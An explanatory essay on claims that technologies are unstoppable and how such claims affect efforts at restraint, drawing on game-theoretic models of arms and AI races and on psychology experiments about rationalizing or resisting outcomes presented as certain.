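# Claims that a technology is unstoppable, and their effect on attempts to restrain it

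## What it means to call a technology unstoppable

An inevitability claim says that a technology will be built or used whatever people decide. People often respond to proposals to ban, delay or limit a new technology with such a claim, arguing that the effort is pointless. In 1998, Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel said that "whatever can be done, will be done", if not by established firms then by new ones, and that stopping technological change was "not an option". The same year, the physicist Richard Seed, who had announced plans to clone a human being, wrote, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf, who quotes both men in a 2024 essay on the magazine *WIRED*, points out that human cloning never came. Grove's prediction is harder to check because it has no date and covers everything.

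Both men were arguing against technological restraint, which is a decision not to develop, test or deploy a technology that looks feasible, whether for a time or for good. Restraint can be narrow. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids its parties to use lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that no army had yet used in battle. The protocol left related uses open, and states went on to develop lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors. The definition requires that a technology look feasible because a technology can also be absent for technical reasons. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile weather modification, but militarily useful weather control still does not exist, perhaps more because of the physics than because of the treaty.

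### Three kinds of claim

A flat claim is that something will happen and nothing can stop it, with no conditions attached. Grove's "not an option" is a flat claim. Such claims are rarer than headlines suggest. MIT Technology Review's *Cloning Can't Be Stopped* has a flat title, but its text makes a weaker prediction, that people will come to accept human cloning, as they accepted surrogate motherhood, "if made medically safe", which is a condition regulators can act on.

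A rival claim is that if we do not build the technology, someone else will. Seed's second sentence is an example. According to Karpf, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes the same argument and wants the public to root for his company because another would otherwise build artificial general intelligence. An opponent can test whether the rival exists, whether it has the money and the skill, and whether it would carry on if everyone else stopped. An agreement that also binds the rival would remove the basis for the claim, whereas a flat claim leaves nothing to negotiate about.

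A conditional warning is a forecast that something will happen unless people act. It can sound like an inevitability claim, but it calls for the opposite response. In October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders released a video warning that AI and robotics might destroy perhaps 100 million jobs within ten years, and proposing a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy to prevent the damage. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), treats Sanders as a determinist because the video presents AI as an outside force to which society can only adapt. Zachary has a point, since Sanders treats the harm as preventable but more or less takes the arrival of the technology for granted. A viewer persuaded by the video might campaign for a shorter week without considering whether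 to slow the technology. It therefore helps to ask whether a speaker is calling the invention, its spread, or its effects inevitable.

### The ideas behind the claims

The theory behind claims that a technology is unstoppable is usually called technological determinism. It combines two independent propositions. The first is that technology develops by its own internal logic, with each step making the next more or less automatic. The second is that technology, once it exists, shapes how people live and govern themselves. Inevitability claims depend on the first. Someone could accept the second without it, believing that the car remade the American city but that different laws and subsidies would have produced fewer cars.

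The theory has a poor reputation among scholars. Lawson writes that its being wrong is one of the few things the recent literature agrees on, though he thinks this agreement hides a problem in how that literature treats technology. Most researchers in the field study how firms, users and governments shape a technology while it is still unsettled. The theory is more widely accepted outside universities. Zachary quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who complained some 25 years ago that his colleagues had stopped noticing how widely everyone else believed in runaway technology, and finds that nothing fundamental has changed since.

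Hindsight may be one reason for the gap. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who argues that we see the technologies that won and know little about the alternatives or the decisions that eliminated them, so we assume that there was no other path.

Determinists also have a respectable argument based on competition. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that states adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other states, so stronger competition makes leaders more willing to speed adoption. Governments still choose in this account, but those that choose slowly run a risk, and over decades the pressure may push them all the same way. This is the best support for the claim that a technology is unstoppable because rivals will pursue it. It does not support the claim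 that a technology is unstoppable whatever the circumstances, because Milner and Solstad treat competition as something that varies, and because they study the adoption of technology that mostly already exists abroad, which is a different matter from whether anyone will be first to build a technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful statement of the long-run view. His technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He argues that neglecting a line of research only delays the capability it would lead to. Even if funders withhold money from it, general progress in instruments and understanding continues, and eventually either somebody reaches the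 same capability by an indirect route or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. The second possibility is successful permanent restraint. Anyone who accepts the conjecture has therefore already assumed that permanent restraint will fail, at least for important capabilities, so the conjecture is not evidence that it must. Bostrom offers the idea as a conjecture, allows that someone might find it plausible while looking for exceptions, and says that his general view of technology does not require a strong form of determinism.

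In his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman identified three claims that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution: that a reform will backfire, that it will endanger earlier gains, and that it will achieve nothing. He called the last the futility thesis, and in The American Prospect he defined it as the claim that attempts at social engineering are "powerless to alter the natural order of things". People who call a technology inevitable make the same argument about a ban, with scientific progress in place of the natural order. The argument is attractive because a speaker who can show that a ban would fail need not show that the technology is good. Karpf describes this as changing the question from "if" to "when".

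Hirschman found that reformers had their own version, which holds that a policy deserves support because history is moving towards it and resistance is futile. He advised them to drop it, along with the argument that disaster will follow unless they get their way, because both appeal to fear in place of reason. His advice against predicting disaster would also rule out many conditional warnings. He told reformers to take the futility thesis seriously too, and it is sometimes correct, so putting Hirschman's label on an argument does not refute it. In the 1990s, for example, the American government tried and failed to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, and Sandberg attributes the failure largely to how easily algorithms and code spread.

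### Why "eventually" does not mean "unstoppable"

Suppose that the completion conjecture is true. Very little follows about any particular proposal for restraint.

The conjecture doesn't say when a technology will be built. Sandberg, who thinks it broadly plausible, supports it with the case of Charles Babbage, who envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, though workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. The example is fair evidence that what can be done will be done, but it also shows that a feasible machine can go unbuilt for more than a century and a half. Even a fraction of that delay would be welcome to anyone who wanted to delay a dangerous technology.

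The conjecture also concerns capabilities rather than particular devices. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer, so a world that had never made vacuum tubes could still have had computers. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a given technology may never appear if another provides the same capability. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, "or even that it will be used at all". Restraint covers testing and deployment as well as development, and the conjecture has no bearing on testing or deployment.

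The order in which technologies are invented can also greatly change history. Sandberg observes that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. For someone deciding what to fund or forbid this year, the order and timing of inventions may be most of what is at stake.

Those who think restraint is futile still have a serious reply, which comes from Sandberg's review of past bans. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong and when many parties have a say. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough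 for most technologies, but it might not be for a cheap one with which one person could kill millions. Sandberg expects somebody to develop such technologies sooner or later, whatever the law. Delaying them would still be worthwhile if defences arrived in the meantime, but it would not guarantee safety.

### How a claim might change a decision

The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, whom Zachary also quotes, hold that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". They do not specify the consequences in that remark. At least four are possible, and some would counteract others.

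People who believe a technology is unstoppable may give up trying to restrain it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a pioneer of computer science, wrote in the 1970s that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it relieves those who believe it of responsibility. If a weapon seems certain to be built anyway, an engineer has less reason to refuse to work on it and a legislator has less reason to spend a year on a bill to restrict it.

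People who believe a technology is coming regardless may race to have it first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written chiefly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly achievable in the near future and could lead to a new type of bomb, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb to beat a German programme. Zachary notes that the German programme never became a sustained effort. Giving up and racing are the two responses that could make an inevitability claim self-fulfilling.

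When someone confidently announces that nobody can stop a technology, its opponents may mobilise because they conclude that they have little time. Times Higher Education's *Seed plants an idea* (1998) reported that within a week of Seed publicising his plans, President Clinton, the US Congress and the French president, Jacques Chirac, were calling for a ban.

Or people may try to manage the technology rather than stop it. In his chapter, Sandberg concludes that some people will get around bans, so he focuses mostly on differential technology development, the principle of advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it. It isn't obvious whether this helps or hinders restraint. The principle includes delaying dangerous technologies, which is a form of restraint. But a government that has decided to manage a technology may stop asking whether to build it, and may discuss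 "guardrails" without anyone having explicitly decided to proceed.

### How to tell whether it did

The four effects point in different directions, so a story that fits one of them proves little. A historical case is informative to the extent that four questions can be answered from the record.

1. Who made the claim, and to whom? An essay that no legislator read cannot have moved a vote, while a sentence from a trusted adviser might have.
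2. What did the people with the power to decide do next? The claim has to come before the decision, which is easy to get wrong when the same people repeated it for years.
3. What reasons did they give? Private minutes are better evidence than speeches, since a politician may cite a rival to justify what he already wanted.
4. What else could explain the outcome? Cost, technical failure, weak demand and public disgust can all end a project without any help from an argument about inevitability.

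Even the quick reaction to Seed is harder to interpret in light of these questions. Clinton had already halted federal funding for human cloning research after the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly, so the opposition was not new. Seed had also announced a plan along with his prediction, and politicians may have been responding to the plan.

How often people repeat a claim is poor evidence of its influence. By Karpf's account, *WIRED* routinely presented human cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002. Governments around the world were moving to restrict it during that period. Investment can also lead to the claim, rather than the reverse, because people are most likely to call a technology unstoppable when money is already pouring into it. The Convivial Society observes that some of those who profess AI's inevitability work very hard to impose it. They may doubt that it is inevitable, or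 they may equally believe that it is coming and want to own it.

A failed prediction does not show that the claim was harmless, or that it backfired. At least three explanations fit the fact that human cloning did not arrive. The claims may have frightened governments into acting. Cloning may have been much harder than its promoters said, since Dolly took 277 attempts. Or the bans may have held simply because hardly anyone wanted the technology, as Sandberg thinks. A false claim can also do damage if it loses a ban some votes or delays it by some years, even if the ban eventually passes. Nor does a prediction that comes true show that the claim had any effect, because the technology might have arrived just as soon if nobody had called it inevitable.

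## How expecting others to build can change whether they do

A claim that rivals will build a technology can be self-fulfilling, but only in some situations. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show which situations these are. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a technology or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs to one country, and the other faces the same ones.

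| | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best. They value building alone less, perhaps because the technology endangers its owner too, and holding back alone least. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each country will hold back only if it expects the other to.

Suppose one country thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Restraint yields 4 if the other holds back and 0 if the other builds, for an average of 4p. Building yields 3 if the other holds back and 2 if the other builds, for an average of 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3.

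Suppose each government starts out thinking the other will hold back with probability p = 0.8. Restraint then has an expected value of 3.2 and building 2.8, so both hold back. Then a respected adviser persuades them that rivals never hold back for long, and p drops to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and building 2.6. Both governments build and get 2 each, although the technology is no more useful than before and both would still prefer the 4 they would each get if neither built.

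The adviser's claim changes the outcome here only because p was close to the threshold. A fall from 0.95 to 0.8 would have left both countries holding back, and if p had started at 0.5, both would already have been building. A government that rejects the claim may still build if it thinks its rival believes the adviser, because it should then expect the rival to build. A public claim may therefore do more damage than the same claim in a private memo. Real governments often have little to base p on, as when American officials decided in 1950 whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

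Now suppose building alone is worth 5, as it might be if the technology let its only owner dictate terms to everyone else. Building then yields 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p, so a country does better to build even if it is certain that its rival won't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the inevitability claim doesn't change what either country does, because both would have built anyway.

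Verification, meaning the ways parties check on each other, can help in the assurance game even if it is imperfect. Suppose that inspectors would find a secret programme early enough for the other country to start its own. Holding back alone would then be less disastrous, so its payoff rises from 0 to 1. Restraint yields 1 + 3p, the threshold falls to 1/2, and the adviser who lowered p to 0.6 no longer does any harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors achieve nothing if they only reduce the harm to the country that holds back alone, because building still beats restraint by 1 whatever p is. They would also have to reduce the gain from building alone. If early discovery let the rival catch up, so that the payoff from building alone fell back to 3, the countries would be in an assurance game again.

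### When there are many possible builders

Most technologies have more than two potential builders. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will.

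Suppose ten laboratories each build only once a certain number of others are building, with thresholds running from 0 to 9. The laboratory at 0 builds whatever the others do, which is enough for the laboratory at 1 to build. Those two are enough for the laboratory at 2, and so on until all ten are building. If the laboratory at 1 were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, only the laboratory at 0 would build, even though attitudes across the group would be almost the same.

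Suppose someone then tells the more cautious group, wrongly, that two laboratories are already building. The two laboratories with a threshold of 2 join the one that was building anyway. With three building, the laboratory with a threshold of 3 starts too, and the rest follow until all ten are building. When the laboratories discover the error, none has a reason to stop, because each now has nine rivals.

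If the model is right, anyone attempting restraint should worry more about the early movers than about average enthusiasm. A government that stopped only the laboratory with a threshold of 0 in the original group would have stopped all ten. A group of keen laboratories that are each waiting for one other to begin will build nothing. Real thresholds shift, and secret programmes leave everyone guessing how many others are building, so a confident forecast can have more influence.

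### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The laboratories' mistake is an example of what Merton (1948) described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, he defined such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His example was a bank run, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail.

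The prediction that a rival will build is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if it was false when made. This is the case in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, when both had intended to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the prediction is accurate from the start because each side does better by building whatever the other does. Anyone who accuses a speaker of causing a race therefore needs evidence that restraint was possible before the speech.

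A bank run also shows when such prophecies are likely. Each depositor does better to withdraw if the others do, can't see what the others intend, and must act quickly and separately. Deposit insurance works much like the verification described above, by reducing the loss to anyone who stays put in the mistaken belief that others will too.

A self-defeating prophecy fails because people believe it and act to prevent the predicted outcome. They must dislike that outcome and have a means of stopping it, such as a law or a treaty, and enough time to use it. Richard Seed's cloning announcement reached politicians who did not want to clone anyone and could vote for a ban. The same forecast can also lead some people to fulfil it and others to prevent it. "Someone will do this within five years" may make a laboratory that wants to be first work faster, and may also make a parliament that wants to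 prevent the work act sooner.

A prediction that others will build can also be self-defeating in commerce. If a market has room for only one or two producers, a firm that expects ten rivals may stay out. Expecting others to build encourages building only where being left behind is worse than competing with many rivals.

### When competition does the work without the claim

Some technologies might spread even if nobody had ever called them inevitable. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), proposes a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies choose their technologies, but those that choose poorly fall behind in military and economic competition. They then lose wars or markets, or copy more successful societies to avoid losing them, and over time the survivors come to resemble one another. Milner and Solstad describe leaders who hurry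 because they fear coercion, but Dafoe's mechanism would work even if leaders feared nothing, because competition would remove those whose societies fell behind.

Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can each be right under particular conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. Competition may leave societies few choices over centuries and across continents, but laws and personalities have far more influence within one country or one decade. The effect of competition also depends on whether rivals are strong enough to punish a laggard and whether the technology gives its users a real advantage.

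Competition can also change the game that governments think they are playing. In the assurance game, a country that builds alone gets 3 and its rival gets 0, while each gets 4 if neither builds. A government that cares only about the gap between them will prefer to build alone, so it will build no matter how much it trusts the other side. I think this is the best reason to doubt that an assurance game describes bitter military rivals.

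### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Individuals use the same reasoning when deciding whether to take a job or a contract. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people tend not to take the argument very seriously once they consider particular cases. But he thought anyone who judges decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute. If the outcome will be the same either way, such a person seems to have no reason to refuse.

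When one developer stops and others continue, the outcome is seldom exactly the same. Suppose the leading laboratory is nine months ahead of the next one and stops. If nothing else changes, the technology arrives nine months later. If the runner-up hires the leader's staff, the delay might shrink to three months, but it disappears only if the replacement is immediate and complete. A substitute may also be less able, or may take over only part of the work. The argument that others will build the technology anyway therefore depends on how quickly and how well they would fill the gap, which people who use the argument rarely estimate.

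Replacement can also make matters worse. If a careful laboratory steps aside and the runner-up is more reckless, the product may arrive nine months later but be more dangerous. This is a serious argument for the careful laboratory to continue, but it depends on evidence that the laboratory really is more careful and that its presence doesn't make the others hurry.

Glover also argued against treating a tiny effect as no effect. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one baked bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are left with no lunch. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) lists alongside the example, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An engineer who brings a dangerous project forward by a day is in much the same position.

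Refusals can also influence other people. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that an act that seems to make no difference does make some where there are what Glover called spirals. The effect could be large, as in the example of the ten laboratories, where the eight with thresholds above 1 never start if the laboratory with a threshold of 1 refuses outright. Other objections apply even if someone else would fully replace the person who refuses, such as the view that it can be unfair not to do one's part whether or not it affects the result. These objections may persuade an engineer to resign, but they won't delay the technology.

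### Models of the AI race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. If both men meant what they said, they were describing an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the others do. But an executive risks little by promising restraint on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

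Whether the payoffs fit that description depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets it first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning, while a country at the baseline pace has a smaller chance, x, against one that accelerates. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore changes a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

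If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, the gain is 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and an assurance game if c is 3. Two officials who agree about everything except the danger can therefore disagree about whether trust is worth building. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

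Two assumptions in the model by Abraham and colleagues favour acceleration. The first is that one country is certain to develop the technology, so restraint can only mean going more slowly. The second is that a single accelerating country creates all the danger, so a second adds none by joining in, which is Glover's "no difference" argument in mathematical form. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. When they repeated the race over many rounds, cooperation became easier to sustain if the decisive breakthrough was unlikely in any one round and steady progress brought large benefits in the meantime. A forecast that the breakthrough is imminent can therefore undermine restraint even without any claim about rivals.

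Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, on the racers' own assumptions, a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all tasks) is an assurance game. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might attack to prevent it, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and whoever ran it could dominate their own country. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because the more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back. In the opening example, raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 8 lowers the confidence needed from 2/3 to 2/7.

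In one of their less encouraging illustrations, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, so it builds. Given its own 10 per cent risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers try their own estimates of the risk.

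*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for when trust decides whether two states pause or race. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever they expect of each other. In between, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers those limits to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, so a flat claim that it is unstoppable could encourage a race simply by making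 both states surer that someone can win it.

They also argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, polls and government summits. These are weak evidence of what leaders expect their rivals to do, and two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also finds a middle range, using a different model. When players can choose only between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, both patterns are stable if the maximum risk from unsafe development is between about 52 and 92 per cent.

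*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the model closest to an inevitability claim. Two firms advance a technology that becomes no safer as it improves, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop at or before a definite point. If the firms are slow to detect a stop, endless racing can sustain itself, because a firm that stops falls behind while its unaware rival continues.

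Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. They examine a case in which a rational firm would stop immediately if the other did. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes, even if neither is the type that never stops. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and both outcomes are self-sustaining. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

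Better monitoring helped in the simple example, but it does not always help in this model. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which rules out both stopping at once. That outcome becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough. AI firms may be hard to monitor because their most advanced systems are often private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which internal capabilities become observable only after a delay. A laboratory that stopped research today could keep releasing stronger systems for months from work it had already done, so it would look to its rivals as if it had never stopped.

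## Experiments and surveys on outcomes presented as certain

In the models above, a forecast changes what people expect others to do, while their own preferences stay fixed. Psychologists have some evidence that preferences can change too, and in opposite directions. In anticipatory rationalization, people come to like an outcome more because they expect it to happen. In reactance, people who feel pushed resist a restriction and value the threatened freedom more. Someone who hears that a technology or a ban is certain could respond in either way.

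### Liking what seems likely

An ordinary survey can't show whether expecting an outcome makes people like it. Voters tend to expect the candidate they like to win, but the reason may be wishful thinking. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, therefore manipulated the expectation. In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within one per cent. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

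Republicans rated Bush higher when his victory looked more likely, and they also rated Gore higher when the forecast favoured Gore. Democrats also rated Gore higher when he looked more likely to win, but the similar rise in their ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern, which counts against a simple bandwagon effect, in which the uncommitted should be the easiest to sway. Party still affected ratings far more than the forecast did, and Republicans continued to rate Bush much higher than Democrats did.

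Kay and colleagues saw several weaknesses in this study. The election was very unusual, and partisans may differ from other people in ways besides how much they care. The forecasts also showed people what their fellow citizens preferred, which can change minds without rationalization. In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Some read about an increase and others about a decrease, either very large or small. When the change was very large, students rated it more favourably the more likely it seemed, even if it was an increase. Likelihood did not affect their ratings of small changes.

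The effect therefore seems to depend on people caring about the outcome. Kay and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an earlier study, in 1991, found no rationalization. It had asked students about events such as higher ticket prices for sports matches. If the pattern holds for technologies, an unqualified claim that a technology is unstoppable would soften the views of people with a lot at stake, such as workers who fear for their jobs, and would have little effect on those who are indifferent.

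### Certain bans and nearly certain ones

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) concludes that whether people rationalize a restriction or fight it depends on whether the restriction is certain.

In the first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and students told it was probable viewed them less favourably. The second difference was only marginally significant across the whole sample. Both differences were clear among students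 who drove often, and neither appeared among those who rarely drove.

The second study tested how 258 American adults responded to a ban on using mobile phones while driving. Participants read that the ban was certain, that there was a quite small chance officials would vote it down, that there was a reasonable chance they would, or nothing about a ban. Half of each group read about the United States and half about India. Those who read that a US ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than it did to the control group. Those who read that the US ban might fail said it mattered more, and a small chance of failure had about the same effect as a reasonable one. The versions about India made no significant difference. This suggests that people weren't simply treating a law's certainty as a sign that it was sensible, because they should then have responded the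 same way to a ban in India.

These results are neat, but the samples are small. Dividing 258 people among eight groups leaves about 32 in each. The results also fit poorly with the earlier work. In the tuition study, students liked a large change better at 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, although nobody had called it certain. In the driving studies, a very likely restriction made people more hostile, and only a certain one made them more favourable. One possible explanation is that a speed limit restricts what people do, whereas a new president or a higher bill does not, at least not directly. If so, the response to a new technology would depend on whether people experience it as a restriction. An optional gadget restricts nobody, but a worker whose employer insists on an AI system may well feel restricted, and might then resist more strongly on hearing that its arrival is almost certain.

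Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as less than absolute if it is uncertain, incomplete or limited in time, though they tested only uncertainty. A moratorium is temporary or open to review, so it may provoke the people it restrains. An opponent who says that a ban will never hold could also stiffen resistance to it by making it look uncertain. If supporters could make the ban look final, the same psychology would help them. But Laurin and colleagues doubt that Americans would rationalize a law under which the state arranged all marriages, however certain it was.

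### Before and after a rule takes effect

An expected change affects people's views less than one that has taken effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin compared people's views just before and just after a change that everyone already knew was coming. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the three studies. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more positive about it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. Once a smoking ban covered parks and restaurant patios, Ontario smokers recalled doing less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. Americans became more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency within three days of his inauguration, including those who had wanted someone else and those who thought he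 had performed badly that day. Laurin had registered the plan for this last study in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale, combining survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on 4,629 more. In one experiment, 719 people imagined a 30 per cent tax rise on cars, alcohol or meat. Those who imagined it as still to come were angrier with the government than those who imagined it already in place. In another, 600 people considered a ban on commuting by car, and those who imagined it as still to come thought more about what they would lose and less about what society would gain. Reynolds (2025), in *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed*, reports that European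 opposition to workplace smoking bans dropped considerably where the bans came into force, as in Belgium and Scotland.

The people in the "before" groups expected a policy and were angry about it anyway. This doesn't necessarily contradict Laurin and colleagues, since a planned policy may not feel certain, and comparing a planned rule with an existing one doesn't measure how people would have felt with no rule in prospect. But it suggests that announcing something as settled does much less to win acceptance than putting it into effect. If so, whichever side acts first would have the advantage, because people would adjust to a ban passed before a technology is in use, or to a technology already in millions of homes.

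Anger at a restriction can do harm before it fades. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) studied attitudes to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination in Germany and the United States, and found that reactance to a mandate could make people less willing to have a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. A government that restricts one technology might likewise lose some of the goodwill it needs to restrict another.

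No direct replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments appears to be in print, and the related evidence is mixed. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, participants considered an environmental scheme that was voluntary, compulsory and presented as an absolute restriction, or compulsory and presented as a relative one. Neither compulsory version produced significantly more reactance than the voluntary one. The sample was small enough to miss a real effect, but the study does not support the idea that a softer restriction provokes people and an absolute one calms them. Kay and colleagues relied partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. A large group of laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments and did not get the expected result. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, point out that one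 failed procedure does not refute the theory and that other procedures may still support it.

All of this research concerns elections, fees and rules about everyday behaviour, and none of the researchers told anyone that a technology was unstoppable. They measured attitudes, anger and recollections, so they can't say whether people who come to accept an outcome also stop campaigning against it.

### Messages about AI

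No published experiment appears to have compared support for restraint between people told that AI is inevitable and people told that it can be stopped. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, but it would be hard to vary only that claim, since a text that calls AI unstoppable can easily also make it sound more powerful, dangerous or imminent.

The experiment closest to testing claims of certainty varied the technology's arrival date. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned Americans to read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a fourth group saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Menon called beliefs about the risks of automation "stubborn". The result suggests that a conditional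 warning may not mobilise the public just by sounding urgent. But every dated version presented the technology as coming, so comparing them cannot show whether people respond differently when its arrival is left in doubt.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, compared two ways of describing AI in a nationally representative survey. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. An opened Pandora's box suggests disaster as well as something nobody can undo, so the danger alone may explain the lower support.

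The strongest sign that people's sense of control over AI can shift comes from *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American communications research group. Researchers gave participants in focus groups and interviews a short definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no human awareness. Some participants had argued earlier that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. After reading the definition, they talked about AI as something humans could control. The focus groups had only 36 members in all. *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes larger survey experiments with 7,867 adults, but these tested messages about matters such as bias and responsibility, not inevitability. It is also unclear whether the definition would raise or lower support for restraint, because participants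 felt more able to control AI but also less afraid of it, and so may have seen less need to control it.

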